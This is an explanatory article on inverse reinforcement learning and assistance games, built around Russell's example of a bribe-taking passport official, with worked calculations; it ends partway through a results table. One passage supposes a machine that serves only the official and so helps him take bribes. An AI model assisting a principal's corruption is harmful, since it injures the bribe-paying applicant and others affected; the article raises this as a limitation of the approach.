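# Inferring human goals from behaviour with inverse reinforcement learning, and what goes wrong when people act corruptly

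## The corrupt official and the problem of reading goals from actions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means working out what an agent wants by watching what it does. Engineers use it to teach robots from human demonstrations, and economists use closely related methods to predict how people would respond to untried taxes or prices. IRL is also part of one proposal for making powerful AI systems safe. A machine that serves people has to find out what they want, and their choices provide abundant evidence, although some of those choices are mistakes or crimes.

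Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, took up that difficulty in his April 2017 TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI* (Russell, 2017). He proposed machines whose only objective is to realise human values, which they don't know at first and learn about mainly by observing human choices. By "values" he meant whatever a person would prefer their life to be like, not anything especially moral. He expected his audience to object to learning from human choices, since people behave badly and do not want a robot that behaves like them. He answered that the robot could understand the motive without copying the behaviour. For example, a passport official may take bribes because he needs to feed his family and send his children to school. Russell said a machine could understand this without becoming a thief, and "it'll just help you send your kids to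 school."

There are two claims here, and either could be wrong without the other. The first is that a machine could infer from the official's conduct that he takes money for his children's sake and not for some other reason. The second is that, once it had inferred this, the machine would help him by honest means. Russell said that he did not expect a quick solution and that the real difficulties are people themselves. He also said that a machine that understood someone's bad motives might help the person resist them, "if appropriate", which is different from helping the official with the school fees.

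### Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

Most work on IRL models the person as facing a Markov decision process (MDP), a formal description of choice over time. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it by five parts, which are easier to follow with the official in mind:

- A set of states $S$. A state is a situation: how much money he has, whether he has paid the school, whether there is an envelope on the counter.
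- A set of actions $A$, such as taking the envelope or refusing it.
- Transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Taking the envelope leads to a state with more money and, with some probability, to one with an inspector in it.
- A reward function $R(s,a)$, a rule that gives a number to each situation and action, standing for how much he wants it.
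- A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that lie further off. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 per month, a unit of reward a year away counts for about 0.28 of a unit today.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. The policy is what an observer can see, at least with enough watching. The reward function stays out of sight. The value of a policy from a starting state $s_0$ is the total discounted reward it brings on average:

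$$V^\pi(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Single actions have values too. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for what the agent can expect in total by doing $a$ now and choosing as well as possible ever after:

$$Q^*(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')$$

So the value of taking a bribe includes the immediate reward and whatever the bribe makes possible or puts at risk later. An action can have a high value even if it brings no immediate reward.

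Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with rewards and searches for a good policy. IRL runs the other way. The observer knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, has a record of what the agent did in which states, and looks for the reward function that best explains the record. (Arora and Doshi's definition also assumes that the observer sees every step perfectly, which is a lot to ask when the agent is hiding an envelope.)

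### Copying the policy or inferring the reward

A simpler way to learn from people is to copy them. In behaviour cloning, the most basic form of imitation learning, a program learns directly from examples which action to take in each state. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) compares this with IRL using the example of an expert who demonstrates routes through a city. Behaviour cloning produces a rule for where to turn, while IRL estimates what made the expert's routes good, and a planner can use that estimate to find its own routes.

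Arora and Doshi, crediting Russell, explain that a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function still applies. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a 2018 experiment in which Fu and colleagues trained simulated four-legged "ants" and then disabled two of the legs. The ant trained to match an expert's behaviour failed completely. Fu and colleagues had also inferred a reward function separately from the workings of the original body, and an ant trained with it could learn a new, crawling gait.

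Economists infer preferences for much the same reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past data alone could not show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues, whose 2022 study Rawat and Rust summarise, estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed how the same owners would behave under other rates.

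Learned rewards do not always transfer in this way. Fu and colleagues' proof that their method recovers the true reward applies only when the world has no chance events and the reward depends on the state alone. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) finds that methods that arbitrarily pick one of the reward functions that fit the behaviour often fail in new settings. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the result that rewards do transfer if the observer has watched the expert in sufficiently different environments. They then work on choosing those environments well, because demonstrations are expensive to collect.

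A machine that copies the official's policy takes bribes, and so does one that infers his reward function and then pursues it in his position, with his wage and his two actions, because by assumption that reward function is what made bribery attractive to him. Inferring the reward function is therefore not enough to prevent bribery. Russell's approach also requires the machine to treat the reward function as information about what someone else wants, and to have other ways of serving those wants. This is the idea behind his assistance games, models in which a machine serves a person's reward function without knowing what that function is.

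### Allowing for mistakes

Russell gave a second example in the same talk. Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, made a move that lost him a game against a computer, but nobody concludes that he wanted to lose. An observer needs a behavioural model to infer what he wanted from the move he made. Such a model is an assumption about how a person's wants produce their actions, including the ways in which those actions fall short of what the person wants.

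The usual choice is Boltzmann rationality. Better actions are exponentially more likely, but mistakes happen:

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q^*(s,a')\big)}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better action. *Human irrationality* (2021) calls it the "rationality constant". At $\beta=0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit the person always chooses the best action. Suppose there are two actions and one is worth 1 unit more than the other. The person picks the better one 50% of the time at $\beta=0$, 73% at $\beta=1$, 88% at $\beta=2$ and 99% at $\beta=5$. Only the difference between the two values matters, so adding the same amount to both leaves the percentages alone. And $\beta$ means nothing apart from the units of reward: doubling all the rewards and halving $\beta$ gives the same behaviour.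 (In economics papers, including Rawat and Rust's, $\beta$ is often the discount factor instead.)

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives one justification for the exponentials in the Boltzmann formula. If a person settles for a good enough result, so that their average reward falls short of the best possible by some fixed amount, many patterns of choice could produce that average. The pattern that adds no further assumptions (formally, the one with maximum entropy) follows the Boltzmann formula, and the larger the shortfall, the lower the $\beta$.

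Economists derive the same formula, as Rawat and Rust describe, but assume that the person makes no mistakes. Each option has some extra appeal or drawback that the person can see and the observer cannot, so deliberate choices look random to the observer. If the official refuses an envelope one month, he may have made a mistake, or he may have noticed a stranger in the queue. For a single decision, both explanations can give the same probabilities.

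*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on training AI systems from people's comparisons of their outputs, still describes the model as the standard one for human decision-making. It proposes varying $\beta$ with the expected reliability of each answer, instead of the usual practice of using one fixed value. Others think the problem goes beyond the choice of $\beta$. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) grants that the formula is useful but argues for richer models that would represent people's reasons for acting as well as how often they err.

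### Where the idea came from

Economists were the first to work on inferring preferences from behaviour. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on what people are observed to buy, rather than on satisfactions that no one can measure, an approach later called revealed preference. In control engineering, Kalaba and Bellman (1963), in *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control*, looked for the criteria that would make a given policy optimal, and Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on linear systems with quadratic costs founded the field of inverse optimal control. Economists developed statistical methods for inferring preferences from single choices (Daniel McFadden, 1973) and from sequences of choices (John Rust, 1987). Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, brought the problem into machine learning, partly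 as a way to model human and animal behaviour. Two years later he and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and identified the main obstacle, which is that a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, from 2024, inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips with a model of 360 million parameters and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

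### The official in numbers

An invented case makes Russell's example precise enough to calculate with. An official earns 500 a month. His living costs are 400 and the school fee is 300. After living costs he has 100 left, so he is 200 short of the fee. An applicant offers him a bribe of 200, and he can pay the fee only if he takes it.

Rewards are in separate units, which are not money. Taking the bribe costs him 1 unit in risk and distaste, whatever his motive. Refusing counts as 0. There are three hypotheses about what he gets in return:

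- He wants the schooling paid for. The benefit of 2 units comes from the fee being paid, and the money is only a means.
- He wants cash. The benefit of 2 units comes from having the extra 200, whatever he later does with it.
- He enjoys the act. The benefit of 2 units comes from taking the bribe, perhaps from the sense of power over the applicant.

| Hypothesis | Benefit of taking the bribe | Cost in risk and distaste | Net value of taking it | Value of refusing |
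|---|---|---|---|---|
| He wants the schooling paid for | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| He wants cash | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| He enjoys the act | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This is one decision in one month, and the payoffs already include everything that follows from it. The Boltzmann formula can therefore use the net values as $Q^*$ without discounting.

### What else shapes the action

The official's actions depend on the wants listed in the table, but also on his beliefs, the options he really has, and the rewards and penalties that other people attach to those options.

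The official's beliefs include his estimate of the chance of getting caught, which may be far from the true chance. In an MDP, these beliefs are his own version of the transition probabilities. Observers commonly assume that this version is accurate, because otherwise they have to infer both his goals and his beliefs from the same behaviour. Occasionally they can assume the goal and infer the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study of professional tennis players in which Anderson and colleagues assumed that servers want to win the game and inferred from the players' serves what they believed about their chances.

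The official's choice set is the set of actions actually open to him. His wage, his living costs and the fee all affect what he can do. If no bank will lend him 200, an observer who assumes he could borrow it will infer that he prefers bribes to loans. Beliefs and options can also be hard to separate. He may be eligible for a scholarship, for example, but it plays no part in his decision if he has never heard of it.

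Other people also create incentives for the official, such as fines, dismissal, or a superior who expects a share of the takings. These are facts about his office, though how much he minds losing his job is a fact about him. The single unit of cost in the table mixes both kinds of fact, since it includes his own distaste as well as the risk, which depends on the penalty the state has set and how likely he thinks he is to receive it.

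Whether a machine could do what Russell described depends on how far an observer can pull these apart, and on what would follow if it could. There are four positions on the matter:

- Russell and others who work on assistance games hold that a machine which is uncertain about the official's goal can learn about it from his conduct, and can serve it without taking up the corruption.
- Researchers who study the limits of IRL hold that behaviour alone cannot settle what someone wants, because different wants, joined to different assumptions about how he chooses, lead to the same conduct.
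- On a third view, conduct reflects circumstances as much as wants, and a bribe may be better evidence about the official's wage and workplace than about his character.
- Critics of preference-based approaches hold that even a correctly inferred want is not enough to act on, since people can want things that they have no good reason to want, or that others have good reason to refuse them.

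## How a reward function is computed from behaviour

To infer the official's reward function, an observer starts with a record of his actions and a behavioural model, and looks for reward functions that would have led him to act that way. Usually many reward functions fit equally well, so every IRL method needs a rule for choosing among them, and the rule can matter as much as the data.

### Maximum margin

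Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins with the easiest case, in which the observer knows the agent's whole policy $\pi$ and the policy is optimal. Let rewards depend on the state alone. The value of every state then follows from a set of linear equations:

$$V^\pi=(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$$

Here $R$ and $V^\pi$ are lists with one number per state, $P_\pi$ is the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if no other action leads, on average, to better states than the action the agent chose. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the resulting condition in a few lines. For every action $a$,

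$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0$$

The observer knows everything in this expression except $R$, so the expression is a list of linear inequalities in $R$. Any $R$ that satisfies all of them explains the behaviour. Unfortunately, $R=0$ always satisfies them, because any behaviour is optimal for an agent that wants nothing.

Ng and Russell's way out was to look for the reward function that makes the agent's choices look most clearly right. Among the rewards that satisfy the inequalities, they take the one that maximises

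$$\sum_s\Big[Q^\pi(s,\pi(s))-\max_{a\neq\pi(s)}Q^\pi(s,a)\Big]-\lambda\sum_s|R(s)|$$

The bracketed term is the margin, the gap in value between the chosen action and the next best one. Doubling every reward would double the margin, so the method also caps the size of each reward. The last term penalises large rewards, and *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes its effect as sparsity, meaning that most states get a reward of zero and a few nonzero rewards explain the behaviour. If $\lambda$ is too large, every reward is zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) analyses how to choose $\lambda$ to get the sparsest reward function that is not zero everywhere. It also extends the method to records that no single optimal policy could have produced, for example when an expert switches between conflicting subgoals.

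Suppose the official takes the envelope every time. Taking it beats refusing by 1 unit under each of the three hypotheses, so the margins are equal. The penalties are also equal, because each hypothesis has a single benefit of 2 units and the same cost. The method therefore gives no reason to prefer the schooling explanation to the other two, and a program would return whichever its solver reached first.

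An official who sometimes refuses causes a different problem. A perfect optimiser who takes the envelope in some months and refuses it in others, in exactly the same situation, must be indifferent between the two, so the margin has to be zero. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart and colleagues made a similar objection in 2010. Margin methods assume the demonstration is clearly better than every alternative, while real demonstrations are noisy and depend on things that the observer's model leaves out. One solution is to allow exceptions but penalise them. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a version in which the demonstrated action should beat each alternative by 1 unit, with a penalty for any shortfall. It lists as a limitation that the inferred intent may not be ethically acceptable.

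The observer could also keep every reward function compatible with the behaviour instead of choosing one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does this for several imperfect demonstrators, and shows that adding demonstrators can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

### Matching feature counts

People who can drive well usually cannot write down how much a safe following distance is worth compared with a steady speed. This was the motivation for Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$, where each feature is a number between 0 and 1 that records something about the state, such as whether the car has just hit another one. The observer picks the features, and the weights are unknown. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted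 totals of each feature that it brings on average:

$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\Big]$$

The value of the policy is then just $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. So if a machine finds a policy with the same feature expectations as the expert's, it does exactly as well as the expert by the expert's own standards, whatever the weights are. The algorithm gets there by repeated guessing:

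1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list, and return to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, some random mixture of the policies on the list comes within $\epsilon$ of the expert. Abbeel and Ng prove that it stops after a limited number of rounds, and they give a number of demonstrations that is sufficient for the guarantee to hold with probability $1-\delta$:

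$$m\ \ge\ \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

where $k$ is the number of features. With three features, $\gamma=0.9$, 95% confidence and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible total reward, this comes to about 2,900 demonstrations. (That is a worst-case figure, and fewer may do.)

Abbeel and Ng state that the reward weights their method finds need not be the expert's true ones. In a sense, they have no rule for choosing among rewards that fit the behaviour, because they only need a policy.

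This is a serious limitation for Russell's purposes. Suppose the official's features are whether the fee is paid, whether he has the extra 200, and whether he took a bribe. At $\beta=1$ he takes the envelope 73% of the time, and all three features equal 1 whenever he does, so each averages 0.73 per month. A machine in his position that matches these averages takes bribes in 73% of months. If the designer had listed only "fee paid" as a feature and given the machine access to a scholarship, the machine could have matched the average by applying for the scholarship instead. But the designer would then have already decided what the official wants, which is what the method was supposed to find out.

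### Bayesian inference

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a typical record contains too little information to single out one reward function. They proposed to compute a probability for each candidate instead:

$$P(R\mid D)\ \propto\ P(R)\,\prod_i\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q^*(s_i,a_i;R)\big)}{\sum_{a}\exp\big(\beta\,Q^*(s_i,a;R)\big)}$$

$P(R)$ is the prior, the probability the observer gave to the reward function $R$ before seeing the record $D$. The product is the likelihood, the probability under the Boltzmann formula that someone with that reward function would act as the record shows. The left side is the posterior, the probability of $R$ after seeing the record. Multiplying the likelihoods of separate actions assumes that the person follows the same policy throughout and is not experimenting to find out what he likes.

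As long as the official has to pay the fee, taking the bribe is worth 1 to him under all three hypotheses. He therefore takes it with probability 0.731 whichever hypothesis is true, so seeing him take a hundred bribes doesn't change how likely the observer thinks each hypothesis is.

Now suppose that the school waives the fee. If the official wants the schooling paid for, the bribe no longer brings him the benefit of 2 and still costs him 1 in risk and distaste, so taking it is worth $-1$. If he wants cash or enjoys the act, it is still worth $+1$. At $\beta=1$ the probability that he refuses is

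$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1}}=0.731\ \text{(schooling)},\qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{1}}=0.269\ \text{(cash, or enjoyment)}$$

Five refusals in a row have probability $0.731^5\approx 0.209$ under the schooling hypothesis and $0.269^5\approx 0.0014$ under each rival. With an even prior of one third each, the posterior for schooling is

$$\frac{0.209}{0.209+0.0014+0.0014}\approx 0.987$$

| Refusals in a row after the waiver | Wants the schooling paid for | Wants cash | Enjoys the act |
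|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| 2 | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| 3 | 0.909 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Each refusal multiplies the odds of schooling against either rival by $e\approx 2.72$, and each accepted bribe divides them by the same factor. Four refusals and one accepted bribe therefore give schooling a probability of 0.909, the same as three refusals. Refusals cannot distinguish love of cash from enjoyment of the act, however many there are, because the waiver changes neither.

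After five months of watching, the observer is nearly certain of a motive that the bribes themselves could not reveal, which is about the best case for Russell's first claim. But the 0.987 depends on the observer's starting probabilities. A cynic who began by giving the schooling hypothesis only 1%, and split the rest between the other two, would end at about 60% after the same five refusals. The figure also assumes that one of the three hypotheses is true, that the official knows about the waiver, and that nothing else changed with it. If a team of auditors arrived at the same time as the waiver, an official who loves cash would also refuse the bribes.

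A real problem has too many possible reward functions to list in a table. Ramachandran and Amir's program, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk among them. At each step it proposes a small change to the current reward function. It always accepts the change if the new function has a higher posterior probability, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old. Over a long walk, the program visits each region of reward functions roughly in proportion to the region's posterior probability. Working out the best policy for each new candidate takes the most computation, so PolicyWalk keeps the old policy until a change in the rewards makes another one better. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simplifies each step and reports that its method scales better than PolicyWalk.

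Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. They simulated agents that were good but not perfect (one had not finished learning, another planned only a limited number of steps ahead), and their estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's method. The comparison probably favours their method somewhat, since Ng and Russell assumed an optimal agent. It also requires knowing the true rewards, which is possible with simulated agents but not with officials.

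In the Bayesian method, when several reward functions fit the behaviour equally well, the prior determines their relative probabilities. The prior can be flat or favour reward functions in which only a few states matter. Ramachandran and Amir show that if the agent is optimal and the observer knows the agent's whole policy, Ng and Russell's answer is the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, which makes rewards near zero much more likely than large ones. The penalty in the margin method therefore amounts to a belief about what people's wants are like. A Bayesian has to state that belief openly, which I think is an advantage even when nobody can say which prior is right.

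Ramachandran and Amir prove that a machine acting on a posterior over reward functions minimises its expected loss by following the policy that is optimal for the average reward function. Just after the waiver, before any refusals, the average value of taking the bribe is $(-1+1+1)/3\approx 0.33$, so a machine acting in the official's place would take it. After one refusal the average falls to $-0.15$, and the machine would refuse. If the school brought the fee back, the average would return to 1 and the machine would take bribes again, however certain it was about the children.

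### Maximum causal entropy

Many policies produce the same feature counts. Ziebart and colleagues (2010), whose method Rawat and Rust set out in detail, choose the one that is as random as the counts allow, again so as to add no further assumptions. Their measure of randomness is causal entropy:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\mu_D$$

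where $\mu_D$ stands for the feature counts in the record. "Causal" means that only the randomness in the person's choices counts. A 2008 version by the same group measured the randomness of whole paths, including the part due to chance events, and this biased the model towards risky actions wherever chance played a role.

The solution again has the Boltzmann form, and the algorithm finds the weights $\theta$ of the features by going round a loop. The backward pass takes the current weights and works out what each action is worth, starting from the future and moving towards the present:

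$$Q(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a)$$

This gives a policy, $\pi(a\mid s)=\exp(Q(s,a)-V(s))$. The forward pass follows that policy from the starting states and adds up the feature counts $\mu_\theta$ that it would produce. Then comes the gradient step, which raises the weight of any feature that the person produced more often than the model did, and lowers the others:

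$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,(\mu_D-\mu_\theta)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the loop ends when the counts match. Each step also increases the probability of the observed actions under the model, so matching the counts and maximising the likelihood give the same solution.

In the official's case, while the fee is due, the cost of 1 is taken as known and the weights for "fee paid", "extra 200" and "bribe taken" start at 0. The value of taking the bribe is then $-1$, so the model predicts that he takes it 26.9% of the time, but he actually takes it 73.1% of the time. The gap is 0.462 for each feature, so a step size of 1 raises all three weights to 0.462. The model now predicts 59.5%, the next step is smaller, and the weights settle at two thirds each.

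The result fits the behaviour perfectly, but it describes an official who cares equally about schooling, cash and the act of taking a bribe, which matches none of the three hypotheses. The equal split comes from the starting point. If the weights had started at 2 for schooling and 0 for the rest, the counts would have matched at once and the weights would not have changed. When features always occur together, more than one set of weights can produce the single maximum-entropy policy. If the data also include months without the fee, in which he takes the bribe only 26.9% of the time, the same loop from the same starting point reaches 2 for schooling and 0 for the other two.

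The Bayesian method also differs in how it treats later choices. Ramachandran and Amir's $Q^*$ describes someone who may choose imprecisely now but expects to choose perfectly afterwards, while the $V$ in the backward pass allows for imprecise choices later as well. This makes no difference in the official's single decision, but it can over long sequences.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls maximum causal entropy IRL the most popular formulation of IRL. The original version needs a list of all the states and known transition probabilities. Later versions replace the hand-picked features with neural networks and estimate the feature counts from sampled paths, which lets engineers use the method on problems such as controlling a robot's movements.

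### The same formula in economics

John Rust's 1987 model represents the extra appeal that only the person can see as an amount $\varepsilon(a)$ added to $R(s,a)$, and the person always picks the action with the highest total. If these amounts follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right) with scale $\sigma$, the observed choices follow the Boltzmann formula with $\beta=1/\sigma$. The values $Q$ obey the same equations as in the backward pass, and Rawat and Rust call the two approaches nearly identical mathematically. Economists also use the formula to infer values from choices. The logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities gives the difference in value between the two actions, so if an official takes the envelope 73.1% of the time, the difference is $\log(0.731/0.269)=1$.

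Bayesian IRL treats the official's refusals in the other 26.9% of months as mistakes, while Rust assumes that something in those months made refusing worth at least 1 unit more than usual. The backward pass gives his choice a value of $\log(e^1+e^0)=1.313$. Of this, 0.731 is the average reward the observer can explain, and the remaining 0.582 is the entropy of his policy. An economist would interpret the 0.582 as the average benefit he gets from wants the observer cannot see.

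Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about entropy for its own sake, but they mention a 2015 result by Matejka and McKay that gives it a meaning. If learning about the options takes effort, and entropy measures that effort, then a person who gathers information optimally chooses by the same formula. That derivation covers a single decision, and extending it to a sequence of decisions is harder.

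Treating the official's refusals as mistakes or as deliberate choices makes no difference to predicting how often he takes bribes, but it matters a great deal for helping him. A machine that treats them as mistakes would infer that he needs help taking bribes more consistently, while one that treats them as deliberate would infer that he wants to be honest on some days and would try to find out why.

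### Separating the reward from the environment

The methods described so far require the observer to solve the person's whole decision problem again for every new guess at the reward. Adversarial methods avoid much of that work by training two programs against each other. One produces behaviour, and the other, the discriminator, tries to distinguish it from the expert's. When the discriminator can no longer do so, the behaviour matches the expert's. But what the discriminator learns depends on the environment as well as on what the expert wants, which is why the simulated ant trained to match an expert failed when it lost the use of two legs.

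Fu and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the two by giving the discriminator a score with two parts:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s,a)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

The function $g$ should capture what the agent wants as an end in itself, while $h$ should capture how useful each state is as a means to something else. Suppose the official wants the schooling paid for. Holding an extra 200 helps him while there is a fee to pay, but is useless to him once the school waives it. A learned reward for holding cash would therefore be wrong after the waiver, while a reward for the fee being paid would not. The function $h$ is meant to keep the value of the cash out of $g$.

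Fu and colleagues' proof requires that nothing happens by chance and that rewards depend only on the state. The official's case meets neither condition, because an inspector may turn up by chance, and both the official's distaste and his possible enjoyment depend on his action. Rawat and Rust explain that outside those conditions, part of $g$ can move into $h$ without any visible change in behaviour.

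More information about the setting can help. Lee and colleagues (2026) studied readers of serial fiction, who pay for successive episodes and can stop at any time. They assumed that stopping is worth exactly zero, which let them separate the enjoyment of the current episode from the hope of better ones. The official's example also sets the value of refusing at 0, but there it is true by stipulation. A real official whose superior expects a share of the takings may suffer badly for refusing, and an observer who assumed that refusing was worth 0 would misread every bribe he took.

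### Taxi drivers and Google Maps

The best-known successes of IRL concern people choosing routes. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) inferred the preferences of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh from the routes they took. Rawat and Rust report that the model correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths not used to train it. In a much larger Google Maps study, Barnes and colleagues (2024) inferred how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Their work led to better route recommendations.

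These methods suit road navigation unusually well because a turn leads where the map shows and drivers face the same choices repeatedly. Rawat and Rust give this as one of two reasons why a 2023 study of taxis in Shanghai succeeded with Fu and colleagues' method. The other is that the researchers only wanted to match the observed routes, not to predict what drivers would do if conditions changed.

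Matching routes is also a weaker test than identifying motives. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the inferred preferences must be the person's real ones if the aim is to understand their motives, but only need to be helpful if the aim is imitation. A model that sends drivers down pleasant roads is useful even if it infers that they like the scenery when they actually dislike traffic lights.

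Drivers also had little reason to hide or distort their choices, but the official has strong reasons to. Suppose he conceals half the bribes he takes, so those months look like refusals. After the waiver, the probability of a month without a visible bribe is then 0.866 if he wants the schooling paid for and 0.634 if he wants cash or enjoys the act. An observer who knows about the concealment and sees five such months in a row should assign the schooling hypothesis a probability of about 0.70. An observer who assumes the record is complete will still compute 0.987.

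## The case that a machine can serve the goal without copying the corruption

So far the observer has only watched the official. It cannot ask him anything, and he has no reason to help it reach the right answer. Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley change both conditions in a model where the machine works for the official, he knows that it does, and the two succeed or fail together.

### Learning about coffee without wanting it

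Russell's proposal has three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human values, so its own survival is not a goal in itself. It is uncertain what those values are, and it learns about them mainly from people's choices.

The first principle addresses the worry that a machine will copy the people it observes. A robot that watches people in the morning will infer that they want coffee, but "we don't want the robot to want coffee", as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues write in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They permanently fix the machine's objective as maximising the person's reward, so that learning changes only its estimate of that reward.

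A machine with this objective chooses whichever of its own actions would do the official the most good, rather than what it would do in his position. It can do things he can't do or hasn't thought of. Suppose a scholarship would pay the school the missing 200, and the trouble and disclosure of applying would be a loss of 0.5 units to him. If he wants the schooling paid for, the scholarship is worth $2-0.5=1.5$ to him and the bribe is worth 1, so the machine applies for the scholarship.

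That calculation doesn't count bribery as wrong. If the official wants cash, the scholarship is worth $-0.5$ and the bribe is still worth 1. Without the scholarship, the bribe would be his best option under all three hypotheses, and a machine that served only him would help him take it. Russell's conclusion therefore needs either an honest option that the official would prefer or a further condition, which Russell states in the talk, that the machine must respect everybody's preferences, including those of the applicant who pays.

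### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), by extending an MDP to two players, a human H and a robot R:

$$M=\langle S,\{A^H,A^R\},T,\{\Theta,R\},P_0,\gamma\rangle$$

$S$, $T$ and $\gamma$ are the states, transition probabilities and discount factor, as before. Each player has a set of actions. $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters, and $P_0$ gives the probabilities of the starting state and of each parameter $\theta$. The human learns $\theta$ at the start, but the robot does not. At every step, both players see the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward, $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$.

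In the official's case, $\Theta$ contains three possible goals: schooling, cash and enjoyment of taking the bribe. He can take the bribe or refuse it, while the machine can apply for the scholarship, suggest it to him, or do nothing. Because they share one reward, both gain when the machine understands his goal, so no one has to program teaching or learning as separate goals.

General algorithms for games in which both players hold private information can take doubly exponential time. CIRL is easier because the only private information is $\theta$. We can treat it as a problem for one decision-maker, a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not $\theta$, and gives each of them a rule before every move. The official's rule gives his action for each possible motive. The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which part of the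 state is hidden and the decision-maker has to act on probabilities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this POMDP has $|S|\cdot|\Theta|$ hidden states, so three motives only triple the number of states. They also prove that an optimal robot needs only the current state and its probabilities for $\theta$, not the history.

POMDPs are still hard to solve, and the coordinator is hypothetical. The reduction assumes that both players can settle their rules in advance, which may not be feasible with real people, according to the paper itself.

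### Why good performance is not good teaching

Standard IRL assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a person who wants a robot's help should often act differently.

In one example, a woman makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1-\theta$. If $\theta$ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples, and acting alone she would make two of them, worth 1.02. A robot running IRL would infer that $\theta$ is somewhere below 0.5, take the average of that range, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

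They then tested the idea in simulation. A person steered a robot around a grid for the first half of each run, and the robot steered itself for the second half. Rewards depended on 3 or 10 features of the map, with weights that the robot had to infer using maximum-entropy IRL. In one condition, the person collected as much reward as possible. In the other, the person chose a path whose feature counts would also mislead the robot as little as possible, which often meant visiting several rewarding places instead of staying at the best one. For each number of features, they drew 500 random sets of weights and measured regret, the reward the robot lost by not knowing the true weights.

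| | Regret, 3 features | Regret, 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| Person maximises reward | 11.3 | 16.1 |
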